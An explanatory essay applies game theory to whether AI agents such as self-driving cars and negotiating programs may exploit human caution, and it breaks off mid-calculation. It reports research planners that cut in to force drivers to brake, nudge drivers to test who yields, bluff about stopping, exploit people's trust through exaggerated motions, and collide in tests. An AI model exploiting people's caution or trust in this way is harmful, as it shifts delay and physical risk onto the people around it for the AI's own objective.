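# Should AI agents be allowed to exploit the caution of the humans around them?

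## The game of chicken and why the careful player loses

The game of chicken models a conflict in which two parties each want the other to give way, and both get their worst outcome if neither does. The name comes from a dare in which two drivers head straight for each other until one swerves. A car and a pedestrian are in the same situation when they are about to reach the same spot on a road without signals. One of them has to yield by slowing, stopping or stepping aside.

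Automated vehicles, delivery robots and programs that negotiate on someone's behalf now play games of chicken with people. Engineers have to decide how readily these machines give way, or leave a training process to settle it. Whether a machine should win because the person facing it is careful is partly a moral question. But careful players do not always lose at chicken, so the first step is to calculate when they do.

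### The payoffs and the three equilibria

Suppose a party scores +1 for going first while the other waits, and −1 for waiting while the other goes first. If both wait, each scores 0. If neither waits, they collide and each scores −10. That last figure reflects a party's crash cost, which is how bad that party considers a collision, measured in the same unit as the thing at stake. A real collision is far worse than ten short waits, but small numbers keep the sums easy. The car's payoffs are the ones its designers wrote into it or the ones it acts on as a result of its training.

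| | Car yields | Car goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian yields** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Pedestrian goes ahead** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The pedestrian's payoff comes first in each cell. In every cell except the crash, the two payoffs add up to zero, so a concession (the time, space, money or decision that the yielding party gives up) is a transfer from one side to the other.

To predict play, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter by the economist Martin Osborne, defines this as a set of actions in which every player's action is optimal given what the others do. The cell in which the pedestrian yields and the car goes ahead is an equilibrium. If the pedestrian alone switched to going ahead, the pedestrian's payoff would fall from −1 to −10. If the car alone switched to yielding, its payoff would fall from +1 to 0. By symmetry, the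 cell in which the car yields and the pedestrian goes ahead is also an equilibrium.

Mutual yielding is not a Nash equilibrium, since either party could do better by going. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015), an introduction to the field, nevertheless treats it as the conservative and "rational" result of a one-off round, because a player who yields can do no worse than −1, while a player who goes risks a crash. Yielding is sound advice for a player who knows nothing about the other party, but a player who can predict that the other will yield has a reason to go.

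The game also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Let q be the probability that the car goes ahead. A pedestrian who goes ahead gets +1 with probability 1 − q and −10 with probability q, which averages 1 − 11q. A pedestrian who yields gets 0 or −1, which averages −q. If one average were larger, the pedestrian would do better to take that action every time, so the two must be equal, which gives q = 0.1. The same calculation for the car shows that the pedestrian also goes ahead with probability 0.1. Both go ahead and crash with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 100 meetings on average. In another 81 both yield, and in the remaining 18 one goes ahead while the other yields, nine times each.

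Road users don't have to choose at random for this model to describe a street. If one in ten always pushes on and the rest always hold back, a stranger who meets one of them faces the same odds as if each pushed on a tenth of the time.

### When the person has more to lose

A pedestrian has more to lose in a crash than a car does. If the pedestrian's loss from a crash rises to 100 and the car's stays at 10, the two equilibria in which one side yields remain. In the mixed equilibrium, the pedestrian is indifferent when 1 − 101q = −q, where q is the probability that the car goes ahead. This gives q = 0.01, so the car goes ahead only one time in 100. The pedestrian still goes ahead with probability 0.1, because that is the probability that keeps the car indifferent, and the car's payoffs have not changed.

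The pedestrian, with ten times as much to lose, yields no more often than before, while the car yields much more often, which is the reverse of what most people would expect. Crashes fall to one in 1,000. The pedestrian's average payoff improves from −0.1 to −0.01, and the car's stays the same. Each side's mix of yielding and going ahead depends on the other side's payoffs, and a pedestrian with so much to lose will consider going ahead only if the car is almost certain to yield.

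Engelmann and Steiner (2006) prove a related result in *The Effects of Risk Preferences in Mixed-Strategy Equilibria of 2×2 Games*. It covers games where, as in chicken, a player prefers winning to a draw, a draw to giving way, and giving way to a crash. In the mixed equilibrium of such a game, a player's average material payoff rises with their aversion to risk. To keep a more risk-averse player indifferent between the two actions, the opponent has to make the riskier one more attractive, which in chicken means going ahead less often.

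If streets worked like this, there would be little caution for a machine to exploit. But in the mixed equilibrium the car must go ahead exactly one time in 100, and oddly, that frequency depends on how bad a crash would be for the other player. The car also has no incentive to keep to it, since at the equilibrium it would do just as well with any other frequency.

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a different way to choose among equilibria, which they called risk dominance. For each of the equilibria in which one side yields, work out what each player would lose by departing from it alone, and multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is the safer one to settle on. With the unequal crash costs the sums run as follows:

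- Pedestrian yields, car goes ahead. The pedestrian would lose 99 by going ahead (−100 in place of −1), and the car would lose 1 by yielding. The product is 99.
- Car yields, pedestrian goes ahead. The car would lose 9 by going ahead (−10 in place of −1), and the pedestrian would lose 1 by yielding. The product is 9.

Risk dominance therefore selects the outcome in which the pedestrian, who has more to lose, gives way. (When both crash costs are 10, the products are 9 and 9 and the rule picks neither outcome.) A pedestrian with a crash cost of 100 should back down once the chance that the car will go ahead passes 1 in 100, while the car can hold out until the chance that the pedestrian will go ahead passes 1 in 10. If each is unsure what the other will do, the pedestrian has reason to back down first.

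The prediction that the weak give way depends on which equilibrium the players end up in, which the payoffs alone do not determine. Engelmann and Steiner cite work by Martin Strobel on chicken played in its one-sided equilibria, where evolution favours increasingly risk-loving players. Their own result for the mixed equilibrium is the opposite.

Experiments do not establish risk dominance as a firm prediction either. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports on a two-by-two coordination game in which one equilibrium had both a higher payoff and less risk, yet only half of the subjects chose the corresponding action. That game was not chicken, so the finding applies loosely at best. Sometimes accident decides which player yields. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), two simple learning programs with equal payoffs play chicken until one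 always yields and the other never does, and small differences in their starting settings determine which one yields.

On a street, the one-sided outcomes, where one party yields and the other goes, still seem more likely. Road users watch each other approach and can see who will probably give way. They also rarely move at the same instant, which changes the game a good deal.

### Moving first, and being unable to stop

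In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one side moves first and the other sees that move and responds. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), a research review, describes a model of this kind in which the car can continue or slow down and pedestrians can continue, slow down or change direction. In the simpler game in the table, each side can only go or yield. If the pedestrian sees that the car has gone ahead, the pedestrian yields and gets −1, because the alternative is a crash. If the pedestrian sees that the car has yielded, the pedestrian goes. A car that moves first therefore goes ahead and gets +1. A pedestrian who moves first also gets +1, even one who would lose 100 in a crash, as long as the car can still stop.

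A party has moved "first", in the sense used here, only when it can no longer change course and the other party knows it. A commitment is a visible step that removes one's own option to yield. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of commitment in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which argued that strength in bargaining can come from "the power to bind oneself". His main example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer. The seller sees this and must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

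In Schelling's driving example, one driver speeds up until stopping is impossible, and the other has to yield if they realise this. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", under which the two parties to an accident may lose the power to prevent it at different moments. The driver who speeds up deliberately loses that power first. Herman Kahn, a strategist of nuclear war, made the idea famous with a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the opponent. Kahn called the wider class of tactics the "rationality of irrationality". A selection of his writings from the Hudson Institute, which he founded, defines this as the idea that irrational conduct, or the expectation of it, can bring a rational advantage.

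The tactic can fail if the other driver isn't looking or has thrown out a steering wheel too. Schelling describes bargainers who must commit themselves by letter. Each may sign a final demand before the other's arrives, and then no deal is possible. A 1965 review of Kahn's *On Escalation* in The New York Review of Books quotes his warning that the probability of war from playing chicken once too often "may be very high". But it also quotes his observation that a side desperate to settle without any risk of harm "is likely to get a very bad bargain". Both remarks seem right, and the second describes the careful player's problem.

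Most threats in chicken have a further weakness, which is that the driver making the threat does not want to carry it out, either beforehand or after the other driver has ignored it. Schelling's example is a threat to bump a car that does not give up the right of way. Such a threat works only if it is credible, meaning that the other driver has reason to believe it would be carried out. A commitment usually provides that reason.

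Machines are well placed to make a visible commitment not to yield. Schelling noted that a negotiator gains by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change, if the other side can see this. A vehicle's software is close to such an agent, because pedestrians cannot argue with it and the passenger usually cannot overrule it in time. Schelling also suggested, half seriously, that the right of way would go to the first driver to become fully and visibly insured, because that driver would have no reason to avoid an accident. An empty delivery robot with an insured owner is close to that position.

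The threat can be small. A pedestrian for whom a crash is 100 times as bad as yielding should yield to any car that goes ahead more than one time in 100. This is why *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) could use a version of chicken played in small steps, in which the vehicle always keeps a small chance of not yielding.

### Bluffing

A manufacturer might hope to get the benefit of the threat without the danger by building a car that always stops and letting people think it might not. Suppose pedestrians think there is a 5% chance it will keep going. If a crash is worth −100 to a pedestrian, she expects an average of −4.05 from going ahead and −0.05 from yielding. She therefore yields, and the car gets +1 at every meeting without putting anyone at risk.

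Once pedestrians learn enough about the car to put the chance that it won't stop below 1 in 100, going ahead is the better choice for them, and the car gets −1 at every meeting. A machine that will stop gains only while people don't know it will. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia (2018) worried that human drivers and pedestrians could come to dominate the road at the expense of vehicles whose makers program them to avoid accidents.

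A fleet of self-driving cars can't escape a reputation for bluffing by moving to another town, as a human driver could. Thousands of its cars run the same software, so what a pedestrian learns about one car is true of the rest. To bluff, the company must also keep secret how its cars brake, and it is awkward to withhold that from regulators or passengers.

### Why assertive play pays while it is rare

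Biologists know chicken as the hawk-dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the early 1970s to study fights between animals over food or territory. A hawk fights for the resource and a dove backs off. Maynard Smith and Price asked which behaviour would spread through a large population, rather than how two players would reason about each other.

An assertive road user goes ahead where a more careful one would wait, which is not necessarily unlawful or dangerous. The original table scores a crash as −10 for each side. If only 1 road user in 100 is assertive, going ahead averages 0.89 and yielding averages −0.01, so assertiveness is worth copying. If 3 in 10 are assertive, going ahead averages −2.3 and yielding −0.3, because assertive road users crash into each other more often. Going ahead and yielding do equally well when 1 in 10 is assertive, the same figure as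 in the mixed equilibrium. The first firm to make its vehicles more assertive benefits from everyone else's patience, but its advantage shrinks as other firms follow.

That argument assumes that nobody can tell a hawk from a dove in advance. But people can often tell an automated vehicle from a human driver, which splits the population into two groups that treat each other differently and makes the balance in the middle unstable. With the earlier crash losses of 100 for people and 10 for machines, people do better by yielding to machines if more than 1 machine in 100 pushes on. When fewer than 1 person in 10 stands firm, machines do better by pushing on even more often. This continues until machines always go first. If the fleet instead starts out never pushing on, people can end up always going first. The result depends on the payoffs and on how each group behaves at the start, and somebody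 chooses that starting behaviour for the machines.

### Where a person's caution comes from

Caution is a readiness to yield rather than risk a clash. Cautious pedestrians waiting at the kerb all look alike to a driver, but they wait for different reasons, and what a machine gains from their waiting depends on the reason.

One reason the careful player loses is physical vulnerability. A crash that dents a car's bumper can badly injure a pedestrian, so the pedestrian has more to lose. This gives the machine an advantage that lasts even when people know how it behaves. Its maker could publish exactly how often it fails to yield, and people would still be right to step back. But the danger must be real, however small, or people will discover the bluff.

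Dislike of risk is a matter of temperament, and it can differ between two people who are equally easy to injure. Its effect is clearest in bargaining over money, where a failed deal is the equivalent of a crash. Engelmann and Steiner point out that risk aversion helps a player in the mixed equilibrium of chicken but hurts in bargaining, because the averse party worries more about ending with nothing. Suppose two parties split $100 by the standard Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains in satisfaction. If both are indifferent to risk, each gets $50. If one party's satisfaction grows only with the square root of the money, a common way to represent dislike of risk, that party gets about $33 and the other gets $67. An AI agent indifferent to risk would gain the extra $17 when bargaining with such a person, and one that could detect anxiety could choose whom to ask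 for it.

Some people yield to a self-driving car only because they cannot tell what it will do. They may be willing to take small risks, and the car may be certain to stop, but they do not know that. The car gains from their caution only while they remain uncertain, and a clear signal that it is stopping would end that advantage at once. A designer who wants the advantage therefore has a reason to make it hard to tell what the car will do, which the other sources of caution do not give.

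A person may also wait out of respect for a rule, because the light is red or somebody else was there first, without thinking of a collision. Such rules are useful in chicken because they settle which of the one-sided equilibria everyone plays, and neither party gains by disobeying while the other obeys. A machine that goes first because the rule gives it priority gets only what anyone in its place would get. But when a machine pushes in ahead of people who are keeping to their turn, they can insist on their place only by risking the clash the rule was there to prevent.

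In practice, these sources of caution mix. A pedestrian who lets a robotaxi go by may be fragile, nervous, unsure of the car and polite, and the wait alone doesn't show how much each contributes. Changing one factor at a time might. If people start walking out in front of the car once they learn that it always stops, then uncertainty was causing much of their waiting.

Exploiting caution means gaining something because the other party would rather lose it than risk a clash. People may give way like this because they are vulnerable, dislike risk or are uncertain, or because someone abuses their respect for rules. The term leaves open whether the exploitation is wrong, since it applies both to a driver who noses into a slow line of traffic and to a mugger.

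## A self-driving car that plans to make other drivers brake

A driver who edges into a slow line of traffic relies on somebody else to brake. Early self-driving cars generally could not plan on that, because their software treated other cars as moving obstacles. It predicted each car's path, often by assuming the car would hold its speed, and looked for a route that stayed out of everyone's way. A car that plans like this waits for a gap to open, and at a four-way stop it may sit while everybody else goes.

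Sadigh, Sastry and two colleagues at Berkeley (2016) took a different approach in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, using the fact that an automated car's actions affect what nearby drivers do next. Their planner predicts how a driver will respond to each action the car might take, then picks the action whose predicted response suits the car best. If it predicts that cutting in will make the driver brake, and that braking benefits the car, the car cuts in. The work is ten years old and researchers have since changed much of it, but it shows in full detail how a machine can plan to make people yield.

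### Scoring a plan by the response to it

Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the mathematics. Let x be the present position and speed of both cars, u the automated car's planned steering and acceleration over the next few moments, and v the human driver's. Each side has a reward, a number that scores how well those moments go for it. Write R(x, u, v) for the car's reward and H(x, u, v) for the driver's. The planner solves two problems, one inside the other:

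- For any plan u, the driver's best response b(u) is the v that maximizes H(x, u, v).
- The car's best plan is the u that maximizes R(x, u, b(u)).

A planner that treats the driver as an obstacle replaces b(u) with a fixed forecast that ignores how the driver might respond to the car. It then predicts a collision if the car cuts in, so the car merges behind the driver. With b(u), the forecast can include the driver braking in response, and cutting in may be the best plan. A conference poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows the two cases side by side, with the car merging behind the driver in one and ahead in the other.

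This is a leader-follower game in which the car leads. A fuller model would let the driver try to influence the car as well, and look for an equilibrium. Sadigh rejected that partly because nobody had a method for computing one with continuous steering and speed, and partly because people do not solve games while driving. It was also unclear which equilibrium to choose, as in the game of chicken. The simpler model gives the car the stronger position, because the driver treats the car's plan as fixed, chooses the best response to it, and never holds firm to make the car back down. Sadigh conceded that this would work badly in adversarial situations but expected it to be good enough for everyday driving.

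To search among plans, the software has to know how a small change in u would alter the driver's response. It finds this by implicit differentiation. At the driver's best response the slope of H with respect to v is zero, since otherwise the driver could do better by changing v. If the car alters its plan slightly, v must shift by just enough to bring the slope back to zero, which gives

db/du = −(∂²H/∂v²)⁻¹ × ∂²H/∂v∂u

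In a simple case, let v be the driver's speed in metres per second and u the speed of an automated car that has moved in ahead, and suppose the driver maximises H = −(v − 30)² − 3(v − u)². This driver prefers to drive at 30 but gives three times as much weight to matching the speed of the car in front. The best response is v = (30 + 3u)/4. If the car does 25, the driver slows to 26.25, and each further 1 m/s drop in the car's speed slows the driver by another 0.75 m/s. Within limits, the car can control the other driver's speed with its own brakes. Control engineers call a system like this underactuated, because the controller can influence part of it only indirectly.

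The car carries out only the first step of its plan, observes what the driver did, and plans again over the same short horizon, a procedure called model predictive control. Re-planning helps the car recover from surprises. But each new plan uses the same H, so a car that has misjudged a driver can keep misjudging them at every step.

### Learning what a driver cares about

Nobody can observe H directly, so Sadigh estimated it from recorded driving using inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer from behaviour the reward that would explain it.

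In the thesis, H is a weighted sum of five features: distance from the edges of the road, position within the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and closeness to the other car. The closeness penalty extends further along the other car's direction of travel, so being ten metres ahead of or behind it is penalised more than being ten metres to the side.

The learning step is based on the assumption that drivers mostly do what scores well but make errors. The probability of any stretch of driving is proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward, so a path that scores 2 points more than another is about 7.4 times as likely. The algorithm finds the weights that make the recorded driving most probable under this rule. If the person kept well back from other cars even when that meant driving more slowly, the weight on closeness comes out high.

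The recordings came from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes. The planner used that person's estimated preferences to predict how everyone else would drive.

### What the car did, and what drivers did about it

The researchers chose what the human driver should do, but they did not program the manoeuvres the car used to make it happen. They started with an ordinary reward for making progress and avoiding collisions, then added a term for the desired effect on the driver. When the term penalized the driver's speed, the car moved in front and the driver braked. When it rewarded the driver for being further left or right, the car blocked two lanes, which pushed the driver into the third. When the aim was for the driver to cross a junction first, the car backed up slightly from the stop line.

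The car also merged in front of people when its reward covered only its own journey. This result is more important to the question of exploiting caution because a company can produce this behavior without wanting anyone to brake, by rewarding the car for getting somewhere quickly and giving it an accurate enough model of people who will brake.

When the car backs up at the junction, by contrast, the driver benefits. The car visibly gives up its place, and a driver who ignores the offer loses nothing. Influencing a driver therefore need not mean pressuring them. The same mathematics produces both this manoeuvre and the cut-in, and the difference between them comes from R.

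Sadigh tested the model's predictions on ten people with at least two years' driving experience. They drove the human car in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a view from above, with and without the extra term in the automated car's reward. They drove significantly slower when the automated car's reward penalized their speed (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001). They moved left or right according to which side the reward favoured (F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001). At the junction, significantly more of them went first when the car was trying to make them do so (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001). Their reactions went in the predicted direction but did not match those of a simulated driver who followed H exactly.

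These are strong effects for such a small group. But nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so the results provide little evidence of how people yield when they are afraid. The tests also measured whether the car achieved its intended effect, but not the burden on the driver. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) finds that researchers who propose planners of this type still tend to judge them by measures centred on the automated vehicle, such as its speed and acceleration.

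### One merge in numbers

An invented example shows what such measures can miss. An automated car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in the right-hand lane and approaching a truck travelling at 20 m/s. In the left lane, 20 metres behind the automated car, a human driver is travelling at 30 m/s.

If the car waits for the driver to pass, it has to follow the truck at 20 for about five seconds. This puts it 25 metres behind where it would have been, so it loses 1 second at its normal speed. If it pulls out instead, it loses nothing, but the driver has to slow to 25 for the roughly ten seconds the car takes to overtake. This puts the driver 50 metres behind where they would have been, so they lose about 1.7 seconds.

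| | Automated car | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| **Car waits** | loses 1 s | loses nothing |
| **Car pulls out, driver brakes** | loses nothing | loses 1.7 s |
| **Car pulls out, driver does not brake** | crash | crash |

A planner that counts only the car's time will pull out, even though the other driver loses more time than the car gains. The maneuver is more efficient for the car, but it wastes time overall.

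If an attentive driver starts to brake gently (at 2 metres per second squared) one second after the car moves over, the gap shrinks from 20 metres to just under 9. That is unpleasantly close, but nobody gets hurt. If the driver is looking at a phone and doesn't brake, the gap closes at 5 metres per second and is gone in four seconds. A driver who starts braking after three seconds can still avoid a crash by braking a little harder than the attentive driver. After three and a half seconds, only 2.5 metres remain and the driver has to brake hard.

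Even if the car's designers rate a crash as no worse than an hour's delay, which is far too low, pulling out to save one second makes sense only when the chance that the other driver fails to brake is below about 1 in 3,600. The 2016 planner used a single predicted response, which amounts to setting that chance at zero. If the predicted driver always brakes, how badly the designers rate a crash hardly matters. Sadigh listed planning with probabilities as an important next step.

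### Nudging a driver to see who brakes

The researchers had already begun to deal with distraction in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), which combined the planner with a method for finding out what kind of driver the car has met. The car keeps a probability for each type of driver, such as attentive or distracted, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each thing the driver does. Its reward includes a bonus for reducing this uncertainty, so it tends to choose movements that different types of driver would react to differently.

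In practice, the car edges over the lane line to see whether a driver reacts, as an attentive one would. If it just stayed in its lane, attentive and distracted drivers would both carry on, and it would get almost no information. Suppose the car starts at even odds that the driver is attentive, and that an attentive driver would slow down 80% of the time and a distracted one 10%. The probability that the driver is attentive rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%, if the driver slows, and falls to about 18% if not.

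Sadigh tested this with eight people aged 21 to 26, who either watched the road or played a game on a phone while they drove. The car edged into their lane, braked in front of them or crept into a junction. This helped it identify both attentive and distracted drivers better than passive observation did. When the driver was distracted, the car returned to its lane or reversed out of the junction to leave room. In a simulation, the car also slowed and moved aside to learn whether a driver wanted to merge. That driver finished merging sooner, although the car was not rewarded for helping.

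Retreating from distracted drivers is clearly the right policy for safety, but it means that attentive drivers give up their place while people playing with their phones keep theirs. Sadigh notes that an attentive driver who is timid slows down when nudged, while an aggressive one speeds up, so a car could also use nudges to find out who will give way.

The estimates were also far less certain than the merge in the example requires. Averaged over active and passive runs, the car gave attentive drivers a 0.66 probability of being attentive and inattentive drivers a 0.34 probability. Active runs did better than that average, but a car that needs to be right 3,599 times in 3,600 would need a much better test. The test can also be dangerous. Sadigh reports that the car's reward for safety and progress was inadequate in some of the experiments, and that the car came dangerously close to the human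 vehicle and even collided with it.

### Efficient, and sometimes safer

Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, summed up the results of this line of work as driving that is "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". The studies support the first two claims, if efficiency means the car's own progress, but the case for safety rests more on argument than on measurement. A car that hesitates where other drivers expect it to go can cause accidents, and a car that can tell when a driver is distracted can call off a merge that a less perceptive car would attempt. Both points are reasonable, but neither user study tested crash rates, and the thesis called for more emphasis on safety before anyone used the method on a road.

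Some of the same researchers soon found a case in which it failed. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, added a second planner that looks five seconds ahead in a simplified version of the game, while the detailed planner covers the next half second. In tests with simulated human drivers, this car could overtake and merge where a version with only the detailed planner gave up. It also used a new tactic, which Fisac and colleagues call tailgating. When it was stuck behind a slower driver in the left lane, it first closed in from behind because the long-range planner predicted that the driver would move over. If the driver stayed in the lane, the car changed lanes and passed.

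Most of these tests left out the term db/du, which the 2016 planner uses to account for how its own plan will change the driver's response. When the researchers put the term back, the car became more aggressive. In a difficult merge, it tried to move over before it had finished overtaking, and it crashed. The researchers attributed the crash to the assumption that the driver is a pure follower who knows the car's plan in advance and makes way for it.

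Another of their tests shows why re-planning does not solve the problem. They gave the detailed planner a two-second horizon and put it behind a simulated driver who held a steady 24 metres per second. At each step, the planner predicted that the driver was about to accelerate out of the way. The driver never did, and the car had to brake abruptly. The car became more patient only when its model of the driver allowed for more unpredictable behaviour.

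People also change their behavior after they have met such a car a few times. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had 20 people drive a simulated car alongside an automated one and 11 others interact with a drone, over more than 25 encounters. Existing methods influenced people in the first few encounters, then stopped working. A driver whom the car has cut off several times may speed up to get past or to close the gap, but the fixed H of 2016 would still predict that the driver will brake. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) likewise found in a simulator that drivers accelerate differently depending on whether the automated vehicle yields, refuses to yield or responds to them.

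Sagheb and colleagues proposed a planner that accounts for how the car's behaviour changes the driver's strategy over time, and it kept its influence over the driver for longer. They want designers to be able to regulate this influence, partly so that cars do not provoke people into driving aggressively. But learning not to give way is a driver's main defence against a car that keeps cutting in, and a planner that anticipates this learning could also be used to overcome that defence.

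### Putting the other driver's loss into the sum

Fisac and colleagues point out that a planner's assertiveness depends on what its designers reward, and that designers could penalize the car for making others manoeuvre abruptly. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) develops this idea into a general rule, which compares the best the other driver can do under the car's plan with the best they could have done if the car had been accommodating, and penalizes the car for the difference. In the merge above, the difference is 1.7 seconds. If the car weights each second of the driver's time at more than 0.6 of a second of its own, it waits behind the truck. The study also found that adding courtesy to a model of human driving brought its predictions significantly closer to recorded traffic, which suggests that people already show each other some courtesy of this kind.

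Courtesy may slow the car less than its designers fear. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, gave their planner an adjustable "selfishness factor" and tested six settings with 21 people in a simulation where the two cars had to swap lanes. Both cars merged faster when the planner balanced the two sides' rewards. In that task each driver needed the other's space, so cooperation had an obvious benefit, whereas a car stuck behind a truck has less to gain from being polite.

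### Yielding to the aggressive driver

A planner can also adapt to a driver's temperament. *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers* (Chandra, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that observes a driver for five seconds and computes a score from signs such as speeding, overtaking and weaving. It uses a fitted straight line to convert the score into a measure of the driver's attitude to risk, then uses that measure to solve for an equilibrium between the cars. The planner yields to aggressive drivers and keeps a greater distance from them.

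Chandra and colleagues say less about how the planner affects timid drivers. In their simulations, the more conservative of two drivers generally gives way. The automated car has a risk setting too, so if its designers make it bolder than the driver it meets, it should usually go first. Chandra and colleagues expect that knowing people's risk tolerance will let automated vehicles act more confidently and arrive sooner. Some of the time saved would presumably come from cautious drivers giving way.

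Each half of this policy is easy to defend by itself, since giving a reckless driver room prevents crashes and going ahead of a hesitant one keeps traffic moving. Together, they reward aggression and penalize caution, so drivers who noticed would have a reason to weave and speed. The paper's user study does not address this. Its 27 participants judged which of two simulated cars was driving more aggressively, and 26 answered correctly.

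### Using trust, and drawing out intentions

All these planners use the car's movements to change what a driver does, but those movements can also change what the driver believes about the car. People who are unsure of a robot's aims tend to assume that it acts sensibly and infer its aims from its actions. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, argue that a robot which accounts for this will stop acting as people expect and exploit their trust to pursue its own objective more efficiently. For example, a car with a mild preference for the left lane might swerve towards it as though the move were urgent, and a considerate driver would make room. This resembles the bluff of a car that always stops but lets people think it might not, except that no engineer has to decide to deceive anyone. An optimizer with a good enough model of how people interpret movement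 could arrive at the exaggerated swerve just as the 2016 planner arrived at cutting in.

The most recent work in this line, *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), describes a robot that leads people to reveal their goals. It steers a person towards "critical decision points", situations in which people with different goals would act differently next. Someone mixing batter could be making pancakes or muffins, for example, and the next step may show which. The robot scores each situation by adding up how much the predicted actions for the possible goals differ, then looks several moves ahead for a way to reach a high-scoring situation without neglecting its own task. This refines the idea behind the 2016 nudge, and the researchers compared their approach with a method of that earlier kind, among other methods.

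They tested the approach in a shared cooking task with up to 30 possible meals and in a game of hide-and-seek, using simulations and real robots. In both tasks, the robot worked out the person's goal earlier and more accurately than with the comparison methods. The person got more useful help in the kitchen as a result, and the robot caught the person sooner in hide-and-seek. The method assumes that the robot has a list of the possible goals and that the person sticks to one of them.

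## A vehicle that pedestrians must believe might not stop

A car that cuts in ahead of another driver gets the space because the driver expects it to keep coming. But if pedestrians know that an automated vehicle will always stop, they can step out whenever they like, and the vehicle has to wait for each of them. Engineers use the term "freezing robot problem" for a machine that makes no progress among people because it always gives way.

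*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) traces the problem's name to a 2010 paper by Trautman and Krause on robots in dense crowds. Fanta Camara and Charles Fox, roboticists at the universities of Leeds and Lincoln, have worked since 2018 to solve the problem by giving pedestrians some reason to doubt that the vehicle will stop.

### Crossing with impunity

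The best-known argument that self-driving cars will freeze comes from Millard-Ball (2018), whose *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* applies the game of chicken to crosswalks. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a human driver takes a risk, because the driver may be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary for the planning website Planetizen, Millard-Ball points out that a self-driving car is none of these things. As long as it has enough distance to brake, people can cross in front of it with impunity, and cyclists can take the whole lane. Millard-Ball also notes that a player who would rather die than lose has a good chance of winning at chicken, but nobody can sell a car that behaves that way.

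Millard-Ball saw a benefit in this as well as a problem. If cars always yield to pedestrians, cities may become better places to walk. The cars' passengers would have slower trips through town, though, and according to an account from UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball taught, this might put buyers off. Whether a "frozen" car needs fixing therefore depends partly on whether passengers' time matters more than pedestrians'.

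The argument also assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars drive themselves. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's own caveat that while automated cars are a minority, people who are unsure whether an approaching car is automated may keep waiting at the kerb. A car that is clearly automated loses that protection.

Automated minibuses on trial in European cities were easy to recognise. Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle*, report that after a few days some pedestrians seemed to have learned that the buses stopped for anyone, and began stepping in front of them on purpose about once every three hours. This confirms that some people will exploit a machine that always stops, but losing a few seconds every three hours barely delays a bus. The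 prediction of a complete halt assumes that everybody would behave like those few pedestrians.

### Chicken in small steps

In ordinary chicken each side decides once, but real road users adjust their speed all the way to the crossing point. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) therefore turns the game into a series of decisions, called Sequential Chicken. A vehicle and a pedestrian approach the same point at right angles, each along a row of squares. On every turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Slowing is the only way to yield, since neither side can stop, swerve or signal. Each loses a little for every turn the trip takes, and both lose a lot if they collide.

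The later work measures how bad a crash is by the delay, in seconds, that a person would accept to avoid one. This leaves only one number to estimate from people's behaviour.

To solve the game, start near the crossing point and work backwards. Write V(y, x) for what the game is worth to the two players when the vehicle is y squares away and the pedestrian x. The next turn leads to one of four positions:

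| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle slow** | V(y−1, x−1) | V(y−1, x−2) |
| **Vehicle fast** | V(y−2, x−1) | V(y−2, x−2) |

If those four values are known, the table is an ordinary two-by-two game, and V(y, x) is each player's expected payoff at the game's equilibrium. The values are computed outward from the crossing, one step at a time, starting with the nearest.

A version with both players starting four squares away is small enough to solve by hand. Let each turn cost 1 second and a crash 100. As in Soni and Fox, a crash happens when both players are on one of the last two squares, numbered 1 and 0, at the same time. (With a single crash square, a fast player could jump over it.)

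- At two squares each, every combination of moves puts both players on the crash squares, so a collision is certain.
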